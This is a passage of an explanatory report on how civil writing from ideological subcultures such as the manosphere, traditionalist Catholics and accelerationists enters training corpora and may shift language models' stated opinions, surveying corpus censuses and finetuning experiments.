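# How pretraining on ideological subculture writing shapes what language models believe and say

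## What is ideological subculture writing, and how does a model come to learn from it?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It learns to do this from an enormous body of writing, most of it from the public web. Ideological subcultures, groups that share a minority worldview and like to argue for it, have kept blogs and forums there for decades. Some of their writing is abusive, and developers try to remove abuse before training. But much of their writing is civil, such as an essay on why modern dating is unfair to men or a defence of the Latin Mass. Such pages tend to pass the usual filters, so models learn from them along with everything else. It remains unclear whether this changes only what a model can talk about or also the opinions it gives when asked a plain question.

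A *subculture corpus* is a body of text by a self-identified ideological community, with its own vocabulary and shared premises, that mostly passes toxicity filters. The premises matter most, because they let a blogger writing for fellow believers take for granted a conclusion that a newspaper columnist would have to argue for before a mixed readership. Vocabulary has a similar effect, since a writer who uses a community's technical term as an ordinary noun assumes the theory behind it.

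### Three communities

The manosphere is a loose collection of blogs, forums and video channels about men's issues, dating and masculinity. Ofcom's *Experiences of engaging with the manosphere*, an interview study for the UK communications regulator, describes its main ideas largely as adherents understand them. "Red pill" writers, who take the name from the film *The Matrix*, believe they have woken up to how men and women really choose partners. A central term is "hypergamy", the claim that women seek partners of higher status than their own. Men's rights activists hold that family courts, custody rules and responses to domestic abuse discriminate against men. Pick-up artists teach seduction techniques. Men Going Their Own Way (MGTOW) advise men to give up relationships with women. Incels ("involuntary celibates") often accept the "black pill", the belief that their looks and other fixed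 traits make their romantic failure inevitable.

These groups quarrel with one another. According to *Jointly modelling the evolution of social structure and language in online communities* (2024), incels despise the efforts of pick-up artists, and MGTOW writers criticise the reform campaigns of men's rights activists. Evidence given to the UK Parliament describes them as united by a sense that feminism has ruined men's lives and corrupted society, so that men must fight back. Insiders mostly identify with their own subgroup, and many would reject the umbrella term "manosphere". Among the 39 people in the Ofcom study, many of those who knew the word thought that outsiders misapplied it or used it so often that it meant very little.

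Traditionalist Catholics, "tradcaths" in online slang, hold to the worship, devotions and teaching of the Catholic Church as they stood before the Second Vatican Council (1962–1965). Their central practice is the Tridentine Mass, the older Latin rite, which the Mass of Paul VI largely replaced after the council. Pope Francis restricted the older Mass in July 2021 with his letter *Traditionis custodes*. Traditionalists say they are keeping what the Church handed down, and that those who changed it should have to justify the changes. Some also think that current teaching on ecumenism, the search for unity among Christians, blurs the difference between Catholics and everyone else. Traditionalist writing also covers subjects well beyond liturgy. The American quarterly *The Latin Mass*, for instance, argues for traditional gender roles.

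Accelerationism needs more sorting because people with opposed politics use the word. The philosopher Nick Land describes capitalism as a runaway feedback loop in which commerce and industry intensify each other, with mankind as its "temporary host, not its master". Land (2017), in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, sees no difference between intensifying capitalism and destroying it, and recommends intensifying it. Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams had given the word a left-wing meaning in 2013 with their *#Accelerate Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics*. They argue that capitalism now holds technology back, and they want to use its infrastructure for a planned, post-capitalist economy. They think Land mistakes speed for acceleration. Land replies that whatever keeps feeding acceleration is by definition capital, so a left-wing version has no prospect of gaining serious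 momentum.

"Effective accelerationism", or e/acc, is younger and comes from the technology industry's corner of Twitter. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* dates its announcement to May 2022. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, its founders, Jezos and bayeslord (2022), start from thermodynamics, holding that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture more free energy, and that life, intelligence and markets are all such arrangements. They argue that top-down control, including heavy regulation of new technology, suppresses the variation on which adaptation depends. They acknowledge that Land, too, described capitalism as a form of intelligence. Militant accelerationism is a different, white supremacist ideology whose followers hope to bring down society through violence. It is outside the scope of this report, but a corpus built by searching for the word "accelerationism"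 will include some of it.

### Fringe but non-toxic

"Non-toxic" text is text that scores below the cut-off of a toxicity classifier, a program that rates how abusive a passage is. Researchers who study the manosphere mostly use Perspective, a Google tool with scores from 0 to 1. Its "severe toxicity" score is high for hateful or aggressive comments, or ones "very likely to make a user leave a discussion". *Making a Radical Misogynist* (Habib, Srinivasan and Nithyanand, 2022) counts a post as toxic if Perspective gives it 0.5 or more. These scores don't measure whether a text is true, fair or widely believed, so a courteous essay against votes for women can count as non-toxic.

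Manosphere communities differ widely on this scale. *The Evolution of the Manosphere Across the Web* (Ribeiro, Blackburn and colleagues, 2020) scored 28.8 million posts from six independent forums and 51 subreddits (Reddit's topic-based communities). Mean severe-toxicity scores were about 0.15 for pick-up subreddits and 0.20 for pick-up forums. The largest incel forum began at about 0.3, close to the level of 4chan's notoriously abusive politics board. Men's rights groups scored lower than incels and MGTOW. A community with a mean of 0.3 can still contain many posts far above any cut-off. The data end in 2019, after several years in which users had drifted from the milder groups to the harsher ones. Counting misogynist words was no better at detecting worldview. By that measure the forum Rooshv looked much like ordinary Reddit, although the Southern Poverty Law Center, an American group that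 monitors extremism, had listed the site as notoriously misogynistic by 2012.

*Style-Shifting Behaviour of the Manosphere on Reddit* (Aggarwal and Stevenson, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that rudeness is a poor marker of the community. It compares 158,000 posts by some 2,400 manosphere authors in manosphere subreddits with an equal number by other users in 14 large general subreddits. Aggarwal and Stevenson trained logistic regressions, which are simple statistical classifiers, to predict which group a post came from using 78 measurements of each post. Three covered uncivil language (toxicity, impoliteness and negativity), 29 covered syntax and punctuation, and 46 counted words on particular subjects. Because the groups were the same size, guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.5.

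| Features in the classifier | Accuracy | Manosphere posts caught | Other posts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncivil language (3) | 0.56 | 31% | 19% |
| Syntax (29) | 0.59 | 56% | 38% |
| Words for males and females (2) | 0.64 | 41% | 12% |
| All (78) | 0.69 | 64% | 26% |

Of the feature groups tested, incivility was the weakest guide to whether an author belonged to the manosphere, and two counts of gendered words were clearly better. In one example, someone on a general forum asked men what annoys them about other men. An ordinary user complained of too much cologne, while a manosphere author complained of men who put women on a pedestal. The second reply contains no insult, so a measure of incivility would miss it, but it reflects a theory of relations between the sexes.

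Aggarwal and Stevenson's result applies only partly to filtering training data, which they did not test. They studied Reddit comments from 2014 to 2017, some as short as five words, and the origin of a long blog essay would probably be easier to identify. Toxic language was one of the features that marked the manosphere's style, but it was far from sufficient to identify it. Locating this writing by where it was posted is also harder because manosphere users made on average 78% of their posts outside the manosphere, and they kept some of its style on all 14 general subreddits. The stylistic gap between them and other users ranged from small on a world news forum (0.26 standard deviations) to large on a general question-and-answer forum (0.83).

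Some manosphere writing is plainly toxic, but how much of it is toxic is disputed. Researchers for Ofcom found posts that condoned sexual violence on incel forums and calls for violence against women on MGTOW forums. They also found much that they could not easily classify, such as religious arguments for traditional gender roles, dating advice based on assumptions about women's nature, and criticism of particular feminist arguments. Their interviewees were volunteers, and people with harsher views may well not have volunteered. The women's rights organisation FiLiA asked for the study's recall in *Concerns Regarding Ofcom's 'Manosphere' Study* (2025). Montgomery's *Conspiratorial misogyny and the radicalization continuum* (2026) treats male supremacism as one of the most prevalent forms of contemporary extremism, and Aggarwal and Stevenson call the manosphere a hate speech group.

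Part of this disagreement disappears once a text's tone is separated from its content. A misogynist text can be non-toxic in tone, so a low toxicity score doesn't show that its content is harmless. The score still matters for training data because a low one lets the text through the filter. Comparable measurements for tradcath and accelerationist writing are hard to find. The accelerationist texts above are fairly civil in tone. The manifesto does use the phrase "brain-dead onrush", but its target is an economic system.

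### From blog post to model

Suppose a traditionalist Catholic blogger publishes a courteous 1,500-word post arguing that Mass attendance fell in Western countries because the reformed rite took the reverence out of worship. The decline is well documented, but its cause is disputed. The blogger also assumes, without arguing for it, that worship exists to honour God and not to please a congregation.

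A crawler, a program that follows links and saves pages, fetches the post unless the blog's owner has blocked it. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive that a non-profit organisation assembles in this way. Software then strips out the menus and adverts, leaving the essay. Next, deduplication programs compare documents by their short word sequences and keep only one of any set of near-identical pages, such as copies of the essay reposted on sister sites. They don't remove paraphrases, so much of the repetition survives, because communities repeat their arguments more often than their exact sentences.

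Developers next apply quality filters. Some are simple rules about length, stray symbols and repeated lines. Others are classifiers that favour pages resembling textbooks or reference works, and a carefully edited essay that quotes papal documents should do well on these. Toxicity filters use word lists or classifiers with a cut-off. The essay contains no slurs or threats for them to catch, though a word list might wrongly flag the same blogger's post about sexual morality. After filtering, developers set the proportions of web pages, code, books and scientific papers used in training, known as the mixture, which determine whether the essay appears once, several times or never.

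In pretraining, the first and largest stage, software cuts the essay into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it, and training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that fix its behaviour, to make the following quantity small across the whole mixture:

L(θ) = − Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁ ; θ)

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the tokens of a document, θ is the model's parameters, and p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the sum, while one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6.

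The formula has no term for truth or agreement. The loss falls when the model predicts what this blogger wrote, and clues to the author's identity help it do so. For example, traditionalists often call the reformed rite the "Novus Ordo", so a critical sentence is more likely to follow that phrase. When a passage has no such clues, the best prediction blends what different kinds of author might write, weighted by how likely each is to be the author. If a subculture supplies more of the training text, that blend might shift towards it, or the model might learn to use the subculture's habits only in passages that show signs of it. The formula doesn't determine which of these happens, and most of the disagreement about subculture corpora is over this question.

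Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. The last part of pretraining, called midtraining, keeps the same objective but uses a smaller and more carefully chosen mixture, often rich in mathematics, code and reference material. The blogger's essay would probably be left out of this mixture. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Supervised finetuning trains the model to imitate sample answers, preference training uses comparisons between answers, and reinforcement learning uses scores on the model's own output. The essay normally plays no direct part in these stages, but any effect it had on the parameters may persist, or post-training may mask or overwrite it.

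Few researchers can afford to run this whole sequence twice, once with a community's writing and once without. Many instead use continued pretraining, which means giving a finished base model more next-token training on a chosen corpus. This is cheaper but introduces a distortion, because the model sees the corpus last and in concentrated form, whereas the blogger's essay was scattered among a vast number of other pages.

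### What might change in the model

One possible effect of this training is that the model learns what a subculture believes. If a user asks what traditionalists dislike about the reformed Mass, the model gives an accurate answer and attributes the view to them. Historians and content moderators need models that can do this, so removing the knowledge makes a model less useful to them.

A model also learns the subculture's voice. If a user asks for a sermon in the style of a traditionalist priest, the model supplies the right vocabulary and grievances. A novelist and a propagandist could both use that skill. But because the sermon was requested, it is weak evidence of what the model would write without such a request.

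The model's default answers, which it gives when a question neither mentions the community nor asks it to play a role, may also move towards the community's views. For example, when asked why church attendance fell in Western Europe after 1960, the model might now blame the liturgical reform and present this as its own view. If it does so however the question is worded, its *stance* has changed. A stance is a consistent tendency to support or oppose a given policy or claim across differently worded questions. A *worldview shift* is a change of stance in default answers, in one direction across many subjects, including subjects absent from the added text. The term applies if training on essays about liturgy also shifts answers about working mothers or border policy, but not if it shifts only answers about the Mass.

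A model can shift in this way without stating an opinion. Asked about divorce, it might explain as settled fact that women naturally leave for higher-status men, then give balanced and sensible advice. The answer would still contain the manosphere's premise, which a questionnaire about whether the model supports feminism could easily miss.

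## How much ideological writing is in the training data?

The amount of a subculture's writing in the training data probably affects how far that writing can shift a model's predictions. Nobody appears to have published that amount for the manosphere, traditionalist Catholics or accelerationists. Researchers have counted broader categories, mainly left-leaning and right-leaning documents and articles from state media.

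### Counting left and right

Tanise Ceron and colleagues have made the fullest count of political text in training data, first released in 2025 and since revised with newer data. It covers six public datasets. The Allen Institute for AI used four of them to train its open model OLMo 3: Dolma 3 for pretraining, Dolmino 3 for midtraining, and one set each for supervised finetuning and preference training. The other two are pretraining corpora: RefinedWeb, a filtered web crawl, and the Pile, an older collection of web pages, books, papers and code.

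These datasets are too large to label in full, so Ceron and colleagues drew samples. They took 299,915 documents, for example, from the 22.4 terabytes of text in the main corpus of the earlier OLMo 2. Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, then labelled each document as left, right or neutral. The instructions given to the models define left and right in American terms. They count the phrase "death tax" and support for deregulation or traditional values as right, and the phrase "estate tax" and support for social programmes as left. If one model labels a document left or right and the other labels it neutral, the left or right label is kept. If one model chooses left and the other right, Gemma's label is used.

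By this method, about 5.4% of documents in the pretraining corpora are politically engaged, compared with about 2.5% in the post-training sets. Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every dataset, by ratios from 1.66 to 6.28. In the first version of the census, which used OLMo 2's data, the ratios ranged from 2.3 to 12, so the direction of the imbalance is better established than its size.

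The labels contain many errors. Ceron and colleagues tested the two models on 2,923 news articles already rated by human annotators. Each model alone found only about half of the left-leaning articles, but Qwen found 73% of the right-leaning ones and Gemma 68%. Combining the models catches more, because a document counts as leaning if either model labels it that way. If the combination still misses more left-leaning than right-leaning text, the true ratios of left to right are higher than the measured ones. Each model also labelled about one in ten neutral articles as leaning. The error rate on a whole corpus must be lower, because most neutral web text is easier to recognise than neutral political news (common subjects in the census include Python code and arithmetic). But neutral documents are so numerous that even a 1% error rate would account for nearly a fifth of the 5.4%.

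As a check, Ceron and colleagues counted politically labelled documents from 94 news outlets of known leaning. Left-leaning outlets supplied 85.9% of these documents in RefinedWeb, 84.6% in Dolma 3 and 79.9% in Dolmino 3. This is weaker support than it looks, because 74 of the 94 outlets (79%) lean left.

Right-leaning text may come more from blogs than from news outlets, although the revised census offers only indirect evidence for this. Left outnumbers right by about 5.5 to 1 among pages from the listed outlets in Dolma 3, but by only about 2.8 to 1 among all labelled documents in OLMo 2's main corpus. This suggests that right-leaning writing enters more often through other kinds of site, and blogs are the obvious candidate. The evidence is weak because the comparison uses two versions of the corpus and a lopsided list of outlets.

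In a separate count of C4, an older filtered web crawl, *From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) reports a strong progressive lean on social subjects such as abortion and gender equality, but near balance on economic ones. In the census, however, documents opposing free-market policies well outnumber those supporting them. The two studies used different corpora, topics and labelling methods, any of which could explain the difference.

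### Similar stances in different corpora

Ceron and colleagues also measured what the documents argue for. For each of eight policy issues, language models judged whether a document supports the policy, opposes it or does neither. The corpus then gets a score of

S = (supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing)

which runs from −1, when every document with a stance opposes the policy, to +1. The scores below follow from their counts for OLMo 2's main pretraining corpus and its finetuning set.

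| Policy | Pretraining: for / against | Score | Finetuning: for / against | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal society (civil rights, gender equality) | 4,219 / 1,137 | +0.58 | 1,466 / 43 | +0.94 |
| More environmental protection | 1,513 / 376 | +0.60 | 304 / 9 | +0.94 |
| Larger welfare state | 1,427 / 438 | +0.53 | 181 / 15 | +0.85 |
| Open foreign policy | 859 / 534 | +0.23 | 72 / 12 | +0.71 |
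| Law and order | 1,310 / 1,774 | −0.15 | 51 / 115 | −0.39 |
| Restricting migration | 413 / 588 | −0.17 | 17 / 87 | −0.67 |
| Free-market economics | 681 / 2,134 | −0.52 | 44 / 108 | −0.42 |
| Budget restraint | 363 / 1,289 | −0.56 | 17 / 56 | −0.53 |

Political content is rarer in the finetuning data than in the pretraining data, but on most issues it is more one-sided. The same holds for OLMo 3, whose finetuning set is significantly more one-sided than the pretraining corpora on five of the eight issues. One likely reason is that much of this data consists of sample answers about stereotypes, diversity and respect, presumably included to stop the assistant from demeaning people.

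The four pretraining corpora have very similar profiles, with correlations between their scores ranging from 0.93 to 0.997, even though the developers chose and filtered the text in different ways. The strength of a stance does vary. For example, RefinedWeb and the Pile both differ significantly from OLMo 3's two corpora on free-market economics. Still, ordinary curation seems to leave the broad balance of opinion much as it was on the web. We can't tell from these eight scores whether it also preserves a small community's share, since a filter could remove every tradcath blog without visibly changing any of them.

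### Do the models follow the data?

Ceron and colleagues compared the corpus scores with the models' answers to a questionnaire drawn from European voting guides and found an average correlation of 0.88. The models' answers tended to favor the same policies as their training documents, and in most cases they already did so before post-training.

The correlation of 0.88 is uncertain because it rests on only eight issues, which gives a usual 95% confidence interval of about 0.46 to 0.98. Because the corpora are so alike, a model's answers would correlate almost as well with a corpus it had never seen, so the result doesn't show which source an opinion came from. Correlation also doesn't measure how strong the stances are, so a model with the same pattern of stances at a tenth of the intensity would score just as high.

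The labels are another weak point. Language models labeled the documents, and they presumably learned from much the same web text as the models under study. A lean shared by both groups of models could raise the agreement between them. Ceron and colleagues checked the stance labels against 200 documents that people had annotated. On average, about 77% of the "support" or "oppose" labels were right, with 69% right on law and order.

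*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) tested narrower questions and found that models' leanings on 32 US Supreme Court cases matched the documents in their training data better than they matched public opinion surveys. This makes it less likely that the census result is an accident of using eight broad categories, but this finding is also a correlation.

Some evidence points to post-training, rather than pretraining data, as the cause of models' political leanings. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, gave seven pairs of base and chat models short accounts of clashes between two countries and asked which side had acted more justifiably. Six of the seven base models were close to neutral. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 showed no significant preference about China before post-training, but favoured it afterwards at odds of about 18 to 1. Bladon and Bent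 acknowledge that the base models may have leanings that a forced choice doesn't bring out. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) describes a similar pattern in domestic politics, where base models are often fairly neutral and tuned models are further left.

Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, avoided questionnaires altogether. They measured perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text easy to predict:

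perplexity = 2^(average number of bits of surprise per token)

One study ranked five families of parties by how easily language models predicted their manifestos in ten languages, from 0 (hardest) to 4 (easiest). If the models predicted every family equally well, each would average 2. Social democratic parties averaged 3.0 to 3.3, depending on the model, and nationalist and radical-right parties averaged 0.4 to 0.8. These figures barely changed after post-training. In Portugal, the radical-left Bloco de Esquerda was also hard to predict, so a party's distance from the mainstream may matter as well as whether it is on the left or right.

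These results are compatible if post-training changes which answers a model gives without much changing which writing it predicts well. Perplexity would then be only a rough guide to what was in the pretraining data, because unusual style or subject matter also raises it. It is a poor guide to what opinions the model will give when asked.

### What a left-right axis leaves out

Suppose a traditionalist Catholic blogger writes an essay that opposes usury and Sunday trading and wants the state to protect the family wage and the traditional family. Under the census instructions, its economic views count as left-leaning and its moral views as right-leaning, so the labelling models might label the essay right-leaning or balanced. The same blogger's post on the reformed Mass would probably count as neutral because it mentions no policy.

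An effective accelerationist who wants less regulation of technology would also count as right-leaning, but for nearly opposite reasons, because that writer welcomes the market forces that the Catholic distrusts. A left accelerationist would count as left-leaning. In the manosphere, a post about divorce courts might count as right-leaning, but dating advice based on hypergamy could easily count as neutral. Casual conversation is the largest group of neutral documents in the census, with 4,436 out of a sample of 30,000, and would include much forum talk.

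The census's category of right-leaning text is mixed. Four subjects were among the twenty most common for right-leaning documents in Dolma 3 but not for left-leaning ones: internet regulation, business and markets, tax bills in Congress, and Christian faith. A single figure for "right-leaning text" combines all of these, so it might not change if a developer halved the number of libertarian pages and doubled the number of religious ones.

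Labelling text on more political axes helps somewhat. *Beyond Ideological Similarity* (2026) uses tweets labelled on twelve political facets and reports results for each, because an average can hide a gain on one facet and a loss on another. But even twelve facets describe positions on public questions and miss a community's shared premises, so finding a subculture's writing requires some way to identify the community itself.

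### Tracing text to its publisher

One way to estimate how much ideological writing is in the training data is to search for pages from known publishers. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) did this for state media in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*. They took 640 outlets from a database that rates how far governments control them, used a language model to suggest web addresses, and checked the suggestions by hand, which left 1,183 addresses. They then extracted every matching page from FineWeb, a large public training corpus, and its multilingual companion. The resulting dataset, WorldStateMedia, contains 118 million articles in 114 languages.

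State media made up 0.36% of English web text in 2013, rose to about 0.6% in early 2017 and fell to 0.19% by 2025. Its share was far larger in languages with little other writing online, reaching 17.8% in Uyghur and 7.8% in Belarusian. *FineWeb2* (2025) similarly found that Bible and Wikipedia sites on a short hand-labelled list supplied more than half the documents in 70% of its 1,868 combinations of language and script.

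Within English-language state media, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the latest jump mainly to independent outlets starting to block crawlers while controlled outlets mostly stayed open. They applied 2025 ratings to every year, but with 2022 ratings the share still rises from 33% to 82%.

According to *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), 60.0% of reputable news sites completely block at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. Nobody seems to have checked whether ideological blogs are as open as the misinformation sites, but if they are, their share of new crawls will grow even if they publish nothing more.

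### How to estimate a subculture's share

A similar list for a subculture would have to begin with known sites, some of which could be found through their authors' self-descriptions. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) collected the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites from Common Crawl, extracted the roles that individual authors claimed, and measured whose pages common filters would remove. One widely used set of quality rules removed 16% of pages from people who called themselves atheists and 42% of those from jewellery designers. The same method could show how much writing by traditional Catholics survives filtering, but only for those who describe themselves that way on their sites.

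Researchers can extend a list of known sites by following links. For *Mapping the Germanosphere*, Çağlar, Hammer and colleagues identified over 350 websites and social media accounts of the German manosphere and studied links between the sites, as well as guest appearances on YouTube channels. Researchers need to check links by hand, because critics also link to what they criticise. Adding up separate estimates for each community could count the same site twice, because communities overlap. For example, *Mapping the Neo-Manosphere(s)* (2025) cites an influential map that treats traditional Christian conservatives as one of five hubs of the manosphere.

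Web addresses alone won't be enough to measure how much of a subculture's writing is in the training data. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) notes that the blog host blogspot.com is among Common Crawl's most frequent domains. A search has to separate the individual blogs on such a host. The crawl also leaves out pages behind a login, and any list of sites will miss what the subculture's members post elsewhere.

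Searching for distinctive vocabulary can find some of this scattered writing. *Inducing lexicons of in-group language with socio-temporal context* (2024) identifies such vocabulary in over 4 million posts and comments from 50 manosphere subreddits. Its data also include two communities opposed to the manosphere, which are useful for comparison because opponents use many of the same words. A believer, a critic or an anthropologist can use a term like "hypergamy", so a word search must be followed by a check of the surrounding passage.

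Copied passages are harder to misidentify, because a researcher can search a corpus for exact runs of words from known essays. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) describes a searchable index of roughly 600 billion tokens, built as a stand-in for pretraining data that developers keep private. For closed models, a researcher can test whether the model completes distinctive phrases from memory, as in CSMaP's *State media control influences large language models*, a study of Chinese state media. Both methods can show that particular texts were probably in the training data, but they miss paraphrases and so can't give a total.

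To turn a search into an estimate, a researcher would label samples by hand and correct for both kinds of error:

estimated share = share flagged × precision / recall

Precision is the fraction of flagged documents that belong to the community, and recall is the fraction of the community's documents that the search flags. If a search flags 0.02% of a corpus with a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.4, the community's documents make up an estimated 0.03% of the corpus (0.02% × 0.6 / 0.4). Recall is harder to measure than precision because rare documents seldom turn up in a random sample.

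A rough calculation suggests how rare manosphere writing might be. *Discovering Differences in the Representation of People using Contextualized Semantic Axes* (2022) puts seven of the manosphere's main forums at over 800 million tokens between 2005 and 2019. English FineWeb has over 15 trillion. If it included every post from those forums once, they would make up about 0.005% of the corpus, and a random sample the size of the census's (300,000 documents) would contain roughly 16 of them. The share could be higher because this estimate leaves out Reddit, independent blogs and everything since 2019, and repeated crawls can include a page several times. Filters and blocked crawlers would lower it. Each blog would add little. The programmer Simon Willison found that his well-known site supplied 0.0001% of C4, so it would take a thousand blogs of that size to reach 0.1%.

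A community's share of the text on a particular subject may also matter more than its share of the whole corpus. Li and colleagues suggest comparing state media with other news rather than with all web pages. Likewise, most of FineWeb has no bearing on how a model explains hypergamy or the "Novus Ordo". A community could supply a large part of the text about such subjects even if its writing is a tiny fraction of the total.

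## Does training on one-sided writing change what a model says?

In experiments, training on one-sided writing changes what a model says, sometimes after only a few thousand documents. That writing came from governments, party supporters and encyclopedias. Researchers may not have trained a chat model on manosphere, traditionalist Catholic or accelerationist text and then asked for its opinions, or if they have, the work is not well known. The evidence below therefore applies to those communities only by analogy.

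### Early experiments

*Discovering and Categorising Language Biases in Reddit* (2020) trained a word-embedding model, which is much simpler than a modern language model, on text from r/TheRedPill, a manosphere subreddit that then had around 300,000 users. A word-embedding model represents each word as a list of numbers based on the words that usually surround it, so words used in similar ways end up close together. The study measured whether each adjective was closer to words for women or to words for men. The adjective most biased towards women was "casual", because the forum's users talk so much about casual relationships, and several others concerned women's looks. The model had picked up the community's habits of speech, but a word-embedding model can't state opinions on subjects such as divorce law. The result for "casual" is also better evidence of what the forum's users discuss than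 of what they believe.

For religious writing the evidence is less direct. *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages* (2023) trained speech-recognition models on readings of the New Testament, which raised the concern that this might bias them towards a Christian worldview. It found little bias in their transcripts compared with those of models trained on other material. That is mildly reassuring, but a speech recogniser has to write down what it hears, so a worldview has little chance to affect its output.

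The OpenAI report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) covers early experiments in finetuning the company's GPT-2 model on ideological texts. It also notes that GPT-2 strongly associated the word "God" with Christian text, and suggests that the share of Christian writing in the training data might be the reason.

*CommunityLM* (2022) tested a cheap way to study what political communities think. It finetuned one copy of GPT-2 on tweets from Republican communities and another on tweets from Democratic ones, then had each copy complete sentences about politicians and social groups. It compared the results with how Republicans and Democrats had rated the same people and groups in a national survey, and the two copies reproduced the partisan differences well. This shows that a model can learn a community's attitudes as well as its vocabulary, but a copy of GPT-2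 that has just been trained on millions of Republican tweets would be expected to continue a sentence as a Republican would.

Feng and colleagues (2023) continued pretraining language models on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning collections of news and Reddit posts. The models' scores on a political questionnaire mostly moved towards the lean of the added text, though usually not far. When the models were then trained to detect hate speech and misinformation, the left-trained and right-trained versions made different mistakes, so the added text also affected tasks that don't involve stating a political opinion. However, these models were small and lacked the post-training used to produce modern assistants.

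### Chinese state media

A much fuller investigation, *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, appeared in *Nature* in May 2026. Hannah Waight, Eddie Yang and colleagues, some of them from New York University's Center for Social Media, AI, and Politics (CSMaP), ran six studies that trace Chinese state-coordinated news (articles that the state scripts or curates) from training data to the answers of commercial chatbots.

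The first study looked for state-coordinated Chinese media in CulturaX, an open multilingual training corpus. Waight and colleagues compared runs of five words and found that 3.1 million of the Chinese-language documents, or 1.64%, matched this media, roughly 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. The match rate was as high as 24% among documents that mention political leaders or institutions. The second study tested whether commercial models had learned from such text. When given the first half of a distinctive state-media phrase, the models produced the expected second half 3% to 10% of the time, at least as often as they did for phrases from the general Chinese web.

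Neither result shows that the text changed any opinions, so the third study was an experiment. Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, an open-weight Meta model trained mostly on English, and continued its pretraining in Chinese. They trained one version on state-scripted news. They trained others on random Chinese web pages or on state-controlled news that was not scripted but matched the scripted articles by topic and date. They then post-trained the models in English, so any new opinions about China were unlikely to have come from the sample answers used in that step. Finally, they asked the models about Chinese leaders, institutions and politics.

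After training on as few as 6,400 state-coordinated documents, the model gave a more favourable answer than the base model nearly 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. If the two models were equally favourable, that rate would be about 50%. The figure measures how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much, so a slightly warmer sentence about the National People's Congress counts the same as outright propaganda.

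Even if each document ran to 2,000 tokens, the whole set would total about 13 million tokens, a tiny amount compared with the roughly 2 trillion on which Meta had trained Llama 2. But the same articles might have had a far weaker effect if they had been scattered through the original training data.

Part of the change might also come from training on more Chinese text of any kind. A model trained on little Chinese may rely on English-language writing about China, which is often critical. More Chinese text could weaken that tendency even if it were about cookery. The matched news and the random web pages are controls meant to separate this effect from that of the political content, but the 80% figure includes both because it compares the trained model with the base model. The shift also spread to questions in other languages, and it was largest in languages with similar writing systems, whose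 text shares tokens with Chinese. This suggests that the political content mattered, since greater fluency in Chinese wouldn't obviously make a model more favourable to the Chinese government in another language.

Two more studies looked for the same pattern in commercial models, whose training data outsiders can't inspect. If these models had learned from state media, they should give more favourable answers about China's government in Chinese than in English. Nine people compared pairs of answers without knowing which language each was originally in, and they rated the Chinese answer as more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons. The pattern also appeared with questions that real users had put to chatbots and to Chinese question-and-answer sites. It was stronger in larger models and extended to questions about Russia and North Korea. The audits date from 2023 and 2024, but the team has since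 repeated them on current models with similar results.

The last study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of a particular language. Models speak more favourably of the government in that language than in English where the press is less free, but there is little difference where the press is free.

State media is only one plausible cause of these patterns. Ordinary people in an unfree country may write more cautiously about their rulers, or may like them more, and either would affect the web text in their language. A company might also tune its Chinese answers to suit the Chinese market. Waight and colleagues describe the cross-national result as correlational and rely on the China studies for the mechanism. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* that Waight and colleagues suspect the slant is a by-product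 of how developers train models rather than deliberate manipulation. They also call it "unclear" whether future systems will be more or less sensitive to state media in their data.

One worry is that a model's answer "severs information and opinion from their source". A reader of the *People's Daily* knows that it is the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, but a chatbot can give the newspaper's view in the same neutral voice it uses for the boiling point of water. A model would do the same if it explained divorce through hypergamy without mentioning that the theory comes from the manosphere.

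### Wikipedia and Grokipedia

The Llama 2 experiment used articles from China's government, a powerful author, in a language the model barely knew. Another experiment is closer to the case of a civil English-language blog. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) finetuned two sizes of the Qwen3 model on political articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia of Elon Musk's company xAI. Other researchers have found that Grokipedia's political content and sources are to the right of Wikipedia's. Both encyclopedias use a formal, factual style, so a toxicity filter would flag little in either.

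The strength of this design is its matched training data. Elbouanani and colleagues kept only subjects that both encyclopedias cover, which left 52,304 articles from each, and used the same processing and training settings for both. Each model made one pass through its articles, about 165 million tokens for the 8-billion-parameter model and 172 million for the 32-billion-parameter one. Training updated a small set of added parameters and left the original ones fixed, a common way to save computing power. Apart from chance, the two copies of a model could differ only because the encyclopedias covered the same subjects differently.

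The test measured whose arguments the model would accept. Simulated users argued with it for five turns about propositions from the Political Compass Test, a 62-item questionnaire. Each user had one of five political orientations, from radical left to radical right, and users of each orientation defended both the progressive and the conservative answer to every proposition. For instance, a left-wing user might oppose a tax increase because it burdens workers, while a right-wing user might oppose it because the state already does too much. This allowed Elbouanani and colleagues to separate the model's preference for a conclusion from its preference for a kind of reasoning. Other language models judged whether the model ended up accepting or amplifying the user's argument, which the researchers call adoption, and their judgements agreed well with those of human annotators.

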